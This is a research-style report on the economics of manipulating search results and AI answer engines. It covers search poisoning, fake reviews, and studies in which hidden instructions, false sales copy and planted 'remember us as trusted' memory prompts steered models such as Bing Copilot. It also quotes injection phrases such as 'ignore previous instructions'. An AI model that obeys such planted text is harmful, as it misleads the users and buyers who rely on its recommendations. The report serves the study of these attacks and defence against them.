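This doesn't prove that attempts on expensive trending terms were higher. Manipulators who expected to lose against strong competitors may have stayed away, so attempts may have fallen too. They care about p × G, the chance of success times the gain, and p can fall faster than G rises. The 2011 data don't show whether there were many failed attempts or few attempts overall.

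In this study, CPC may also reflect how new a term was. Many trending terms were popular so briefly that Google's tool returned its minimum estimate of 5 cents. A low price could therefore mean that advertisers hadn't yet bid on a new term, rather than that its visitors were worth little. Search engines also have fewer good pages to rank for new terms, which would produce more visible abuse at low prices even if manipulators ignored price.

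The pattern is also less clear between categories than between individual terms. Finance and insurance had the highest average CPC, at $1.26, and malware appeared for 20.2% of its terms, slightly above the 18.4% average. Real estate had an average CPC of $1.02, but malware appeared for 6.2% of its terms. No category had a statistically significant effect when added to the malware regression. A forecaster using categories could therefore get a different answer from one using individual terms, even with the same data.

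Auditing an answer engine by counting manipulated answers has the same problem. If an audit finds few manipulated answers about insurance, it could be that nobody is trying to manipulate them, or that many people are trying and failing because the engine favors established insurers.

### What the abuse earned

Moore and colleagues also estimated how much money the abusers made. They calculated that the advertising sites received about 4.3 million visits a month, based on the number of searches for each term and the chance that a user clicks on a result in each position (43% for the first result and 17% for the second). They then estimated the income from an average visit by adding up the income from three kinds of advertising.

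The sites earned about 2.3 cents per visit, of which pay-per-click advertisements brought in about 1.8 cents. Sites with these advertisements received 94% of the visits, and the researchers assumed that 2% of visitors clicked and that each click earned 97 cents. Banners brought in another 0.3 cents. They pay about half a cent per view, and sites with banners received 53% of the visits. Affiliate links brought in the remaining 0.2 cents, assuming the same 2% click rate and 26.5 cents per click on sites that received 33% of the visits. In total, the sites took in about $98,000 a month. That averages about $155 for each of the 629 advertising domains, though a few of them received most of the visits.

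Malware earned more per visitor than advertising. Criminals who exploited trending terms mostly sold fake antivirus software, which displays a false warning and asks for payment to fix the problem. About 49,000 people a month reached malware that was not yet on Google's blacklist. An earlier study, based on the sellers' own records, had found that 2.16% of people exposed to such software bought it, at an average price of $58. That comes to $1.25 a visit and $61,000 a month. A visitor was worth about 55 times as much to a malware seller as to the owner of an advertising site, so a malware seller could make a living from a much smaller audience.

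These figures are rough. The 2% click rate comes from a Google employee's remark about advertisements in general, and the researchers expected a higher rate on pages crammed with advertisements. But they did not subtract costs. Google kept 32% of advertising revenue, and servers for the largest group of connected sites would have cost about $21,700 a month at list prices.

A more serious limitation for forecasting is that the model uses $0.97 for every click, an average based on popular keywords, instead of a separate price for each trending term. It can estimate how much the whole trade earned, but it can't show whether manipulators earned more from expensive terms.

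### Google's ranking change of February 2011

On 24 February 2011, while the researchers were still collecting data, Google announced a change to its ranking meant to remove low-quality sites. Advertising sites had made up 3.1% of Google's top ten results for trending terms, but a month later their share had settled at 0.47%.

Revenue fell less than the number of results did. Monthly visits from Google dropped by 47%, while visits from Yahoo and Bing, which shared the same results, rose by 11%. Total visits fell by 31%, and estimated revenue fell from $106,000 to $74,000 a month.

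This is better evidence of cause than a comparison between cheap and expensive terms, because the fall came soon after a known event. But the share of advertising sites in Yahoo's top ten also fell, from 2.0% to 0.56%, even though Google's change did not apply there. Perhaps some owners gave up on their sites once they lost their visitors from Google. Or perhaps something else was reducing the number of these sites at the same time, in which case Google's change explains less of the fall. The data also cover only about six weeks after the change.

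Google's change lowered p, the chance of reaching the results, but did not change G, because a site that still reached the top would earn as much as before. The change therefore tested a defence rather than the effect of higher profits. The researchers also did not observe how many new advertising sites people were setting up, so they could not tell whether attack pressure fell. They warned that operators might turn to Yahoo and Bing or switch to malware.

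### Illegal pharmacies

Unlicensed online pharmacies are a useful comparison because their trade is profitable and search engines don't let them advertise. In *Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade*, Leontiadis, Moore and Christin examined how these pharmacies found customers through Google's search results instead. For about nine months in 2010 and 2011, they ran 218 drug-related searches every day and collected up to 64 results for each.

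About a third of the results led to hacked websites, many of which belonged to respected organisations such as universities. The attacker alters such a site so that it responds differently to different visitors:

1. Google's crawler receives the site's normal text plus many drug-related phrases and links, which help the page rank for drug searches.
2. Someone who clicks on the page in the results of a drug search goes straight to a pharmacy.
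3. Everyone else, including the site's owner, sees the normal page.

Because owners saw nothing wrong, the hacked sites lasted a long time, with a median of 47 days.

For trending terms, abuse had been rarer in popular searches, but drug searches showed a different pattern. Hacked sites appeared about equally often for popular and unpopular drug searches, and direct links to illegal pharmacies were more common for popular ones. Searches made fewer than 100 times a month returned an average of 24 such links, compared with 54 for searches made more than 100,000 times. Links to genuine health information fell from 13 to 6. Blog and forum spam, the crudest method of abuse, was the only one that became rarer as popularity rose.

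This comparison uses popularity, not CPC, and is again only an association. But it fits the idea that competition explains the result for trending terms. Popular drug searches had very few legitimate sellers to crowd out the illegal ones. In the first six months, the researchers found nine legitimate pharmacies and 2,129 illegal ones in the results, though their list of legitimate pharmacies was probably incomplete. When legitimate competition for a valuable query is weak, visible abuse can increase with the potential profit.

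CPC can also miss the value of a drug search to an illegal pharmacy. The price comes from an auction that these pharmacies can't enter, so it reflects only what permitted advertisers will pay.

The pharmacies had buyers. The researchers estimated that hacked results received 20 million visits a month from all search engines. They also found 21 payment sites that the pharmacies used, which together had 855,000 visits a month, and attributed three-quarters of those, or about 640,000, to pharmacy customers. Dividing 640,000 by 20 million gives a conversion rate of 3.2%, or about 0.3% if only one visitor in ten to a payment page completed the purchase. Even the lower rate implies about 64,000 sales a month, while a study of Storm, a large network of hijacked computers that sent spam, had estimated about 2,100. The estimate of 20 million visits is the weakest part of the calculation, because it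 assumes that hacked pages received clicks in proportion to their share of the results.

### How the attackers responded to defences

The same researchers kept collecting data until September 2013. *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, 2014) reports that pages redirecting to pharmacies grew from around 30% of results in late 2010 to nearly 60% in late 2012. Google's February 2011 change, which had removed most of the advertising sites from trending results, reduced the pharmacy pages by only 2.3%, and they were rising sharply again by May.

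Defenders also got faster. The median time before a hacked site was cleaned up or dropped from the results fell from around 30 days in 2010 to around 15 in late 2013. Attackers apparently made up for this by hacking more sites. If each hacked site lasts half as long, attackers must hack twice as many to keep the same share of results, and four times as many to double it. The number of hacked sites per 100 results rose from about one to nearly four by late 2012. The match is only approximate, because clean-up times were volatile and kept falling after that peak, but attempts clearly rose while success fell.

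An older result also fits this explanation. In *Juice*, Wang, Savage and Voelker infiltrated a network of hacked websites that promoted scams in search results. The network was fairly small and few sites joined or left it, which they took as a sign that defenders were putting little pressure on it. An attacker whose sites survive for months does not need to keep hacking new ones. A low number of new attempts can therefore reflect weak defences rather than unprofitable attacks.

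The share of redirecting pages finally began to fall in 2013. Browsers had started to hide users' search words from the sites they visited, and the older redirects needed those words. Leontiadis and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation for the fall, but not an established one. Part of the fall also came from attackers changing their methods. Direct links to unlicensed pharmacies became more common, and some attackers had moved to malicious code the crawler could not recognise, although these pages made up at most 7% of results.

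The problem continued after that study. Fittler (2022), in *Prevalence of Poisoned Google Search Results of Erectile Dysfunction Medications*, checked the first 40 Google results for four drugs in each of 12 European countries in November 2020. About 20% of the 1,920 results (380) led to hacked sites. The proportion ranged from 1% in Bulgaria to 39% in Spain for the same drugs, so it is hard to predict where this abuse appears from the product alone.

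Hungarian search results also show how counting only one method can mislead. In August 2019, 43 of the 80 results Fittler examined were hacked sites that redirected to foreign pharmacies. By October 2021, only four were, but direct links to illegal Hungarian sellers had risen from 8 to 34. Someone who tracked only the hacked sites would have seen a 91% drop, while the total number of results leading to illegal sellers fell by only about a quarter, from 51 to 38. The samples are small and don't show why the results changed, but such a large rise in direct links is hard to attribute to chance.

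Unlicensed online pharmacies have also changed which products they promote. *Pick Your Poison*, by Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, found that these pharmacies earned considerable revenue despite the efforts against them. A more recent investigation, *The dark prescription inside the infrastructure of illegal online pharmacies*, lists erectile dysfunction drugs, strong antibiotics and, increasingly, weight-loss drugs among the products they promote most heavily. A forecaster who followed profits would have predicted the move into weight-loss drugs, because they are expensive and in heavy demand.

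### Affiliate links in product searches

Product searches are closer to the questions about deodorants and office chairs that people now ask answer engines. For *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues listed 7,392 searches such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". For about a year, until September 2023, they repeatedly collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results.

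Pages with affiliate links made up 29% of the results from Startpage, 42% from Bing and 41% from DuckDuckGo. In a large sample of English-language web pages, only 2.35% had such links. (The paper's abstract claims that a majority of all search results use affiliate marketing, which these counts do not support.)

Much of the gap between 2.35% and 29% has nothing to do with manipulation. Most web pages aren't about products, so a search for the best headphones should find more affiliate links than a random sample of the web. As a baseline, the researchers ran the same searches on ChatNoir, an academic search engine that mostly matches words and that nobody has much reason to manipulate. Affiliate pages made up 18% of its results. The remaining difference, 11 percentage points for Startpage and 24 for Bing, might come from SEO or from differences between the collections of pages, since ChatNoir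 searched a much smaller and older copy of the web.

Pages near the top of the results also had more affiliate links. The correlation between position and the average number of links had an absolute value of 0.99, but it was calculated from only 20 averages, one for each position, and each average covered a very large number of pages. The number of affiliate links on an individual page is a poor predictor of its position. Bevendorff and colleagues say their measurements describe the results as a whole and cannot explain why any one page ranks where it does.

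An affiliate link is also not evidence of manipulation. Fortune's deodorant guide has them, but so do careful reviews by people who tested the products. When the researchers sorted the most frequent websites by hand, they classified 9% of those from Startpage, which shows Google's results, as spam, compared with 23% from Bing and 31% from DuckDuckGo. Spammers can gain more from Google because far more people use it, yet it had the least visible spam. Better filtering is probably the reason, so this may be another case where the abuse that gets through is a poor guide to where people are attempting it.

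The searches were all commercial, and the researchers did not compare products that pay high commissions with products that pay low ones. Their study therefore supports the claim that affiliate marketing and SEO go together, but it can't be used to predict which product queries will attract the most manipulation. It also provides newer evidence on how long defences last. Google's ranking updates reduced the number of affiliate links in the results, and some spam sites disappeared, but affiliate pages slowly recovered between updates.

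### Fake reviews of hotels and restaurants

Researchers who study reviews have a better way to examine incentives. They compare businesses within one market. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, studied 2,931 hotels in medium-sized and large American cities. They used a difference between two websites rather than trying to identify individual fake reviews. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night there through its site. A fake review was therefore much cheaper and safer to post on TripAdvisor.

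The researchers asked whether the gap between TripAdvisor and Expedia reviews was different for hotels with a stronger incentive to cheat. Simply comparing the two sites would not have worked, because their users differed. TripAdvisor reviewers gave an average of 3.52 stars, and Expedia reviewers gave 3.95.

Suppose 45% of Expedia reviews are five-star for both independent and chain hotels, while on TripAdvisor the share is 36% for independents and 30% for chains. The share is then 9 points lower on TripAdvisor for independents and 15 points lower for chains. That 6-point difference is suspicious. For an independent hotel with 120 TripAdvisor reviews, it amounts to about seven extra five-star reviews.

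Those percentages are invented, but the researchers found a similar difference, estimating that an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner. The average hotel had 120 TripAdvisor reviews, of which 37 were five-star. Hotels also seemed to post fake negative reviews of their neighbours. A hotel next to an independent hotel with a small owner had about six more fake negative reviews than a hotel with no close neighbour. The average hotel had 30 negative reviews in total.

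Ownership can matter because a fake review helps one hotel, but if TripAdvisor or a newspaper exposes it, every hotel with the same owner can suffer. This happened to the Lynch Hotel Group in Ireland. After an executive at one of its hotels asked staff to post favourable reviews, TripAdvisor put a warning on that hotel's page and removed reviews of other hotels in the group.

The condition for when an attempt pays can include this penalty. Let n be the number of hotels that an owner has, q the chance of exposure, and L the loss to each hotel. A fake review pays if

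p × G > c + q × n × L

The researchers mention people who offered to write hotel reviews for $5, so let c, the cost of a fake review, be $5. Suppose a fake review brings in $200 on average and has a 1% chance of being exposed, which would cost the owner $1,000 per hotel. An owner with one hotel then faces an expected cost of $15 and would profit from posting the review. Archon Hospitality, a company with 41 hotels in the study, would face an expected cost of $415 and lose money. With these numbers, posting a fake review is profitable for anyone with 19 hotels or fewer.

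Small owners may also have more to gain personally. Someone who owns and runs a hotel keeps the profit from an extra booking, while an employee of a large company mostly doesn't, and risks being fired. The study can't fully separate the effect of these personal incentives from that of the penalty, so it supports the broader conclusion that hotels with more to gain and less to lose cheat more.

Mayzlin and colleagues come closer to showing causation than the search studies do. Their comparison removes general differences between the websites and between the hotels, and they also control for the hotels' age, star rating, location type and other features. They still have to assume that TripAdvisor and Expedia users have similar tastes for independent hotels. If people who like small, unusual hotels also prefer TripAdvisor, some of the seven extra reviews could be honest. That explanation works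 less well for the negative reviews, because TripAdvisor users would need to have an unusual dislike of hotels next door to independent ones.

Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas reached similar conclusions about restaurants in *Fake It Till You Make It* (2016). They studied the reviews that Yelp's software had filtered out as suspicious, about 16% of restaurant reviews in the Boston area. Restaurants had more suspicious positive reviews when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones, and chains had fewer than independents. Restaurants that faced more competition received more suspicious negative reviews. These are associations, and Yelp's filter makes mistakes. But Luca and Zervas measured reviews that Yelp had caught, while the hotel study by Mayzlin and colleagues measured fake reviews that had got past TripAdvisor's checks. If a difference in filtering had produced the gap between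 independents and chains, it should have pushed the two results in opposite directions. Both studies found more cheating by independents, so independents probably do attempt more fake reviews than chains.

CPC would not have predicted this gap, because an independent hotel and a chain hotel on the same street compete for the same searches at roughly the same click prices, even though the independent has much less to lose if it is caught cheating. Two queries with equal CPCs could therefore attract very different numbers of manipulation attempts, depending on who sells the product. CPC will tend to overstate how much manipulation to expect when most sellers are large companies with reputations to protect, and to understate it when many sellers can abandon an $11 domain and start again under another name.

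## How much does it cost to change an AI system's answer, and how often does it work?

A seller that can abandon an $11 domain loses little if exposed, but it still has to get its product into the AI system's answer. Whether the attempt is profitable depends on its chance of success, p, and its cost, c.

Researchers have published success rates from almost zero to more than 90%. Much of that range comes from what they left out. If r is the chance that the search engine retrieves the page, and s is the chance that the model then favours it over the other text in its context, then

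p = r × s

Most experiments give the model the page directly, so they measure only s, the success rate once the page has been retrieved. If s is 80% but the engine retrieves the page only 5% of the time, the attempt succeeds 4% of the time.

### Hidden instructions in 2024

Nestaas and colleagues ran the best-known early test on live systems. They built 50 pages for made-up products and asked Bing Copilot to choose between their invented cameras and real ones from makers such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended the invented cameras 34.0% of the time when the pages were clean and 59.4% of the time when they contained a hidden instruction. It recommended the real cameras 57.9% of the time. (The figures can add up to more than 100% because Bing could recommend several cameras at once.)

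The 34% baseline is very high for an unknown camera because the researchers' questions named the cameras and told Bing to look on the researchers' own domain, so r was close to 1. They did this partly to keep fake products out of other people's search results. They also ran one test without that help. They added an instruction to their laboratory's GitHub page, which already ranked well for the laboratory's name, and Bing and Perplexity then described the page to users as the most reliable source about the laboratory. Few other pages rank for that question, so we can't infer much about cameras from this test.

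In another test, Bing could recommend either or both of two invented cameras. It always recommended both when neither page contained a hidden instruction, so an attack could not raise the rate for the attacker's camera. Instead, the hidden instruction made Bing recommend the rival less often, and the attacker's camera became 2.5 times as likely to appear as the rival. Someone who measured only how often the attacker's camera appeared would have missed this effect.

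When several sellers attacked at once, Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything, which helps explain why they all lost out. The researchers reported the problem to the companies in March 2024, and Microsoft began adding protections. These results are now historical because newer models have replaced the ones tested.

### False claims in ordinary sales copy

More recent experiments use text that reads like normal marketing. *SafeGEO* uses 100 shopping questions for each of six kinds of product, including office chairs and baby monitors, and collects candidate products and web pages through ChatGPT's shopping feature. For each of the 600 questions, it selects three products that are worse than the best option or fail one of the buyer's requirements. It then rewrites one seller-controlled page for one of these products at a time.

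The 22 variants include false claims that a product meets a requirement, pages that leave out a drawback, and sales pages that look like independent buyer's guides. A few also contain commands to the model. The table gives the average result for the eight most realistic variants, compared with a truthful page in the same format.

| Model | Flawed product in the top three, truthful page | Same, manipulated page | Same, with the best simple defence |
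| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 79.6% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 8.1% | 78.3% | 39.1% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 12.7% | 90.9% | 73.2% |

The researchers also tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger model, and the rate rose from 4.6% to 72.6%. Rewriting the original pages truthfully had raised the rate by no more than 2.3 percentage points on the three models in the table, so the false or misleading content, rather than the tidier format, accounted for nearly all of the increase.

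On Gemma, the share of top-three lists with at least one of the right products fell only slightly, from 71.2% to 67.9%. But the share of lists whose first product failed one of the buyer's firm requirements rose from 16.9% to 75.6%. The harm is therefore greatest when an agent buys its top choice.

The best defence made the model check each important claim against the supporting and conflicting evidence before ranking anything. Telling the model to ignore commands in its sources made almost no difference, because most of the variants contain no commands. Asking it to justify its choices raised the flawed products' rate on Qwen from 78.3% to 85.8%. In a closer analysis of Gemma's answers, the flawed product still entered the top three in 58.6% of the cases where the model had recognised the flaw.

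A defence that halves s may still not deter an attacker. The merchant in the earlier example had a deterrence threshold of 1.5%. If the engine retrieves the page one time in twenty, the best defence on Qwen cuts p from 3.9% to 2.0%, which is still above that threshold, so the merchant can still expect to profit from the attempt.

### Brand strength and rival sellers

*SafeGEO* has one manipulator per question. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) examined what happens when several brands try to manipulate the answer at once. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products, one from a well-known brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands.

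When all ten products had the same price, rating and ingredients, the models chose the real brand in all 670 trials. But Chu and Hou estimate that an invented brand would win half the time if its rating were just 0.075 stars higher.

The next experiment kept the specifications identical and added persuasive text to one invented brand. With authority claims, such as an invented clinical trial, the invented brand beat the real brand 73.3% of the time. With claims that stock was running out, it won only 11.6% of the time. Results also varied widely by model, with authority claims winning 99% of the time on Gemini, 69% on GPT-4o-mini and 55% on Claude. Stronger versions of the same claims raised the rate on GPT-4o-mini to 92.5% but cut it to 8.8% on Claude, so a seller can't write one text that works best on every model.

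In the last experiment, between zero and nine of the invented brands used authority claims. The final column shows the recommendations the real brand lost, divided by the number of optimising brands.

| Invented brands that optimise | Recommendations for the real brand | Average share for each optimising brand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | none |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% |
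| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% |

The first and last shares match Chu and Hou's reported payoff proxy, which falls from 0.802 to 0.007. Once every invented brand cites a clinical trial, the claim no longer distinguishes any of them, and the models go back to choosing the familiar brand.

Chu and Hou's numbers don't quite support their description of this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each brand does best by optimising but all would be better off if none did. The invented brands received no recommendations when nobody optimised, so even universal optimisation left them slightly better off before costs. Only the real brand lost recommendations. An invented brand loses only if its text costs more than its 0.7% share of recommendations is worth. If an attempt costs $60, a brand that optimises alone breaks even when all the recommendations together are worth about $75. When nine brands optimise, each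 breaks even only if that total is about $8,600.

This matters for forecasting because valuable queries attract rivals. A high G can bring in the first few sellers, and their attempts then lower p for everyone who follows. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of GEO research, argues that tests with a single optimiser can't predict what happens after others copy the method. It recommends testing with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pages optimised. (It also describes a model in which sellers face the choice repeatedly and may learn to cooperate.)

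Chu and Hou also ran a small test of retrieval. When a simple search step passed only five of the ten products to the model, it never included the real brand, so recommendations of that brand fell to zero. The invented clinical evidence, which gave a seller an 80% chance of persuading the model, barely changed a product's search score, so it did almost nothing to get the product to the model.

### Posts on the open web

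To measure r and s together, researchers have to publish something and wait to see whether it affects AI systems' answers. In an April 2026 experiment, described in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) wrote articles about an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion question, and posted each on nine public sites that AI systems often cite. They then questioned ten live answer engines every day for a week. Each article contained distinctive details so that the researchers could recognise its influence even when an answer gave no citation.

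Over the week, 17.5% of the 1,004 answers cited one of the articles, and 7.5% repeated one of the planted details. Eight of the ten engines cited the articles about the invented concept, including all four English-language engines (ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity and Grok). Only three engines cited the articles about the product, and only three cited those about the opinion question.

Engines also often cited the articles without repeating the details planted in them. After an engine first cited the product articles, 36.4% of its later answers cited them, but only 4.7% repeated a planted detail. For the invented concept, the figures were 62.9% and 32.2%. Perplexity often cited the articles about the concept but never repeated their details.

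The concept most likely succeeded because nobody else had written about it. An engine searching for a made-up term can find only the planted articles, whereas an opinion question already has many sources. Liu and colleagues warn that they can't isolate the effect of competing sources because the topics also differed in the kind of question asked.

They repeated the experiment with ten more invented topics, including products, foods and places, and posted only three articles on each. Nine of the ten appeared in at least one engine's answers. Engines cited the articles in 32.4% of 2,100 answers and repeated planted details in 28.8%. So the poor result for the first product doesn't mean invented products usually fail.

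These results also show why a forecaster has to define an attempt and what counts as success. The success rate was 90% if an attempt is a set of three articles and success means appearing in any answer, but about 29% if success means changing a particular answer. A forecaster could use the first figure for p and let the second affect G, since a seller earns more when it appears in more answers. Using 29% for both would count the same failures twice.

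The choice of site strongly affected r. In five matched comparisons, a post on a frequently cited site always appeared in AI answers before a similar post on a rarely cited one. The best of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts to appear, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress blog produced no citations in a week. Burke's self-hosted site did better, perhaps because of her Substack post or the longer wait.

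Engines also cite different sites. Liu and colleagues compared the 20 sites that each engine cited most and found little overlap. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) reports that four live engines rarely cited the same pages even when given the same prompt. A seller may therefore have to post on several sites to reach every engine.

### Why some tests find almost no effect

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested nine ways of rewriting a page, including most of the methods that Aggarwal and colleagues had found effective. The tests used more than 1,900 queries about retail products, video games, books, news and other subjects. On GPT-4o-mini, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject moved the page significantly earlier in the answer's citations, and none did on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

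Changing the order of the pages in the model's context had a much bigger effect than rewriting them. For retail products, moving a page to the top raised its citation by an average of 2.77 places, while the best rewriting method raised it by 0.36. Puerto and colleagues conclude that ordinary SEO, which can improve a page's position in the search results, still matters more than rewriting the page for the model.

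Differences in measurement partly explain how this can be consistent with visibility gains of 40% in one study and increases of more than 70 percentage points in another. Aggarwal and colleagues' visibility score counts words, so a page's score can rise without the model citing it any earlier.

Whether the changes were honest explains more of the difference between *C-SEO Bench* and *SafeGEO*. *C-SEO Bench* tested only permitted changes of style and presentation, and they had little effect. Truthful rewriting also had very little effect in *SafeGEO*, so the two studies agree where they overlap. The large effect in *SafeGEO* came from lying about bad products.

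The studies also had different starting points. Puerto and colleagues chose pages at random from a set of relevant pages, many of which already ranked near the top. *SafeGEO* chose products that the models almost never recommended, which left a lot of room for improvement. Chu and Hou made all the products identical, so any claim could break the tie. A real seller with a mediocre product and average reviews is probably somewhere between these cases.

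| Study | What the seller changed | Result | Did the engine have to find the page unaided? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nestaas and colleagues | Added a hidden instruction | Recommendations rose from 34.0% to 59.4% | No, except in the GitHub test |
| Puerto and colleagues | Improved style and presentation | 3 of 54 tests significant | No |
| *SafeGEO* | Added misleading content | Top-three places rose from 3–13% to 73–91% | No |
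| Chu and Hou | Invented clinical evidence | A lone optimiser won 80.2% of recommendations | Only in a small extra test |
| Liu and colleagues | Published articles on public sites | 17.5% of answers cited them and 7.5% repeated details | Yes |

Security studies often make the same simplification openly. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), for example, assumes in its threat model that the search engine returns at least one of the attacker's pages. This assumption is sensible for testing a model's judgement, but it makes the result an upper limit on p.

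None of these experiments used the strongest models available at the end of 2026. The differences between models in the ConsumerAffairs test suggest that a newer model is not automatically safer.

### What the attempt costs

Writing the text is now the cheapest part of changing an AI system's answer. Liu and colleagues drafted their articles with ChatGPT and edited them by hand, and *SafeGEO* used GPT-5.5 to write its manipulated pages. *SlopShape* (2026), a study of AI-written commercial pages, notes that many free tools can reword text automatically and that detectors based on wording have known weaknesses against such rewording. A seller can therefore produce twenty versions of an article for little more than the cost of one.

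Accounts are slightly harder to get. Liu and colleagues tried to open accounts on 22 publishing sites linked to sources that AI systems cite. They rated the barrier to opening an account as low or medium on 19 of them, where an email address or phone number was often enough. On 18 sites, new posts appeared within minutes or with no visible delay. But Toutiao, a Chinese news platform, requires an account to have at least 1,000 followers before it can publish articles, and Reddit communities often require a record of well-received posts and delete promotional ones.

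Sellers can also rent access to accounts that already have a history. Liu and colleagues paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote an invented research technique. Within 28 minutes, the vendor published 13 posts on five sites, at about $1.08 each. An hour later, the Chinese assistant Doubao cited one and repeated its planted details. This was a single purchase on a topic with no competition, so it is better evidence about c than p. Advertised GEO subscriptions cost much more, from $280 a year to $2,500 a month, but many include monitoring and other services.

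A lasting campaign also needs upkeep. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced a network of promotional accounts on three Chinese publishing platforms. The network usually replaces its accounts after a season or two. One client, a bicycle brand, appeared in 1,185 posts from 188 accounts between June 2024 and September 2026, or about 42 posts a month. At $1.08 per post, that would cost about $46 a month. The actual cost could be much higher, because the $1.08 price is based on one small purchase from a vendor that may have no connection to the network.

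Paying for more posts doesn't reliably buy more influence. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, a topic with 20 articles received 5.3 times as many citations as a different topic with one article. Tang and colleagues found no relation between the number of posts about a client and how often AI systems named it. In their October 2026 test, the network's clients appeared in 52% of answers, compared with 68% for leading brands in the same categories. The 52% is not a success rate, because nobody knows how often the clients would have appeared without the posts. The ChatGPT answers came from GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, so they are weak evidence about today's ChatGPT.

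An established brand may get a similar result without paying. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) reports that AI systems named top global brands in 73% of answers on the first day of tracking, mid-sized brands in 44% and small ones in 11%. The top group was very small (n = 11), and the figures don't separate the effect of a brand's fame from that of the number of pages about it. Still, small brands seem to have the most to gain from trying to change an AI system's answers.

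Cheaper posts lower the success rate an attacker needs to break even. If an attempt costs $14 instead of $60, this deterrence threshold falls from 1.5% to 0.35% for the merchant in the earlier table and from 56% to 13% for the affiliate. A defence that lets one attempt in five succeed would deter the affiliate at $60 per attempt but not at $14.

However, p and G are related. Answers are easiest to influence when few other pages address the question, and few people ask most of these questions, including the ones Burke's deodorant won. The most attractive targets are the exceptions, where many people want something but the good sources have disappeared or don't exist yet, as with Russell & Bromley's handbags.

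## Who is trying to manipulate AI systems now, and do they follow the money?

Several groups searched for real attempts to manipulate AI systems in 2026. The commercial attempts they found came mostly from ordinary businesses, and health products turned up repeatedly. It is much harder to tell whether manipulators concentrate where the most money is, because each group searched a different place for a different kind of text.

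### Buttons that plant a recommendation

Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens an assistant such as Copilot or ChatGPT with a request already typed in. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that some companies hide a second request in the button's link, telling the assistant to remember them as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this to its memory, it may favour the company in later conversations.

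Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, legal services, business software, marketing and recipes. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. The researchers traced the practice to free tools, such as the software package CiteMET, which adds the buttons to a website. The cost of an attempt, c, is therefore close to zero for anyone who already has a website.

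The figure of 50 is the number of different prompts, not attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many emails contained each link, how many people clicked, or how often an assistant stored the instruction. It reports only that the results varied between assistants and over time. The search queries it published look for words such as "remember", "trusted" and "cite", so a prompt that avoided those words would probably go undetected. Buttons that nobody had linked to in an email would also go undetected. The email data probably came mostly from organisations that use Microsoft's security products, so companies that sell to other businesses would be overrepresented.

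Planted memories are also hard to price. One prompt asked the assistant to treat a blog as its go-to source on cryptocurrency and finance in future conversations. A cost per click (CPC) applies to a single query, but this instruction could affect the answers to hundreds.

### Instructions hidden in web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports the largest count so far of injected instructions. It covers about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

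That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines, supplied another 3,312, for a total of 15,387. The table shows what the people who wrote the injections apparently wanted. Some injections have more than one purpose, so the columns add up to more than the totals.

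| Purpose of the prompt | Prompts | Hosts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Manipulate a reputation | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

About 10% of the prompts are commercial. They manipulate reputations by telling an AI system to praise a product, cite a page, add a link or give a job candidate a perfect score. Many of the others come from website owners who don't want AI systems to read their pages. One tells the system to print "cabbage" five million times. The price of advertising on a page's topic is unlikely to predict a prompt like that, because its writer is trying to drive AI systems away.

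Even within the commercial group, the ranking depends on whether one counts prompts or hosts. Demands to be cited appeared in 542 prompts on only two hosts, and nearly all of these prompts seem to be copies of one text on one website. Demands for a positive review appeared in 502 prompts on 85 hosts, which makes them slightly less common by prompt count but over 40 times as common by host count. For a forecaster who wants to know how many people decide to attempt manipulation, the host count is more useful.

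Just 54 templates covered 95% of the injections in the whole collection, so defenders can block most of them with a short list of patterns. However, a search for known phrases will find many similar texts. It would miss instructions written in Chinese or in unfamiliar words, and Khodayari and colleagues describe their total as a lower bound.

An archive contains every injection still online, however old, so its total does not measure the rate of new attempts. Khodayari and colleagues looked for older copies of the same pages and found that 8,600 of the 9,676 had already contained an injection three months earlier, so at most 1,076 pages (11%) could have gained their first injection since then. Treating all 9,676 pages as one quarter's attempts would overstate the rate about ninefold, though the true number of new attempts may be higher than 1,076 because injections that appeared and disappeared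 within the three months left no trace.

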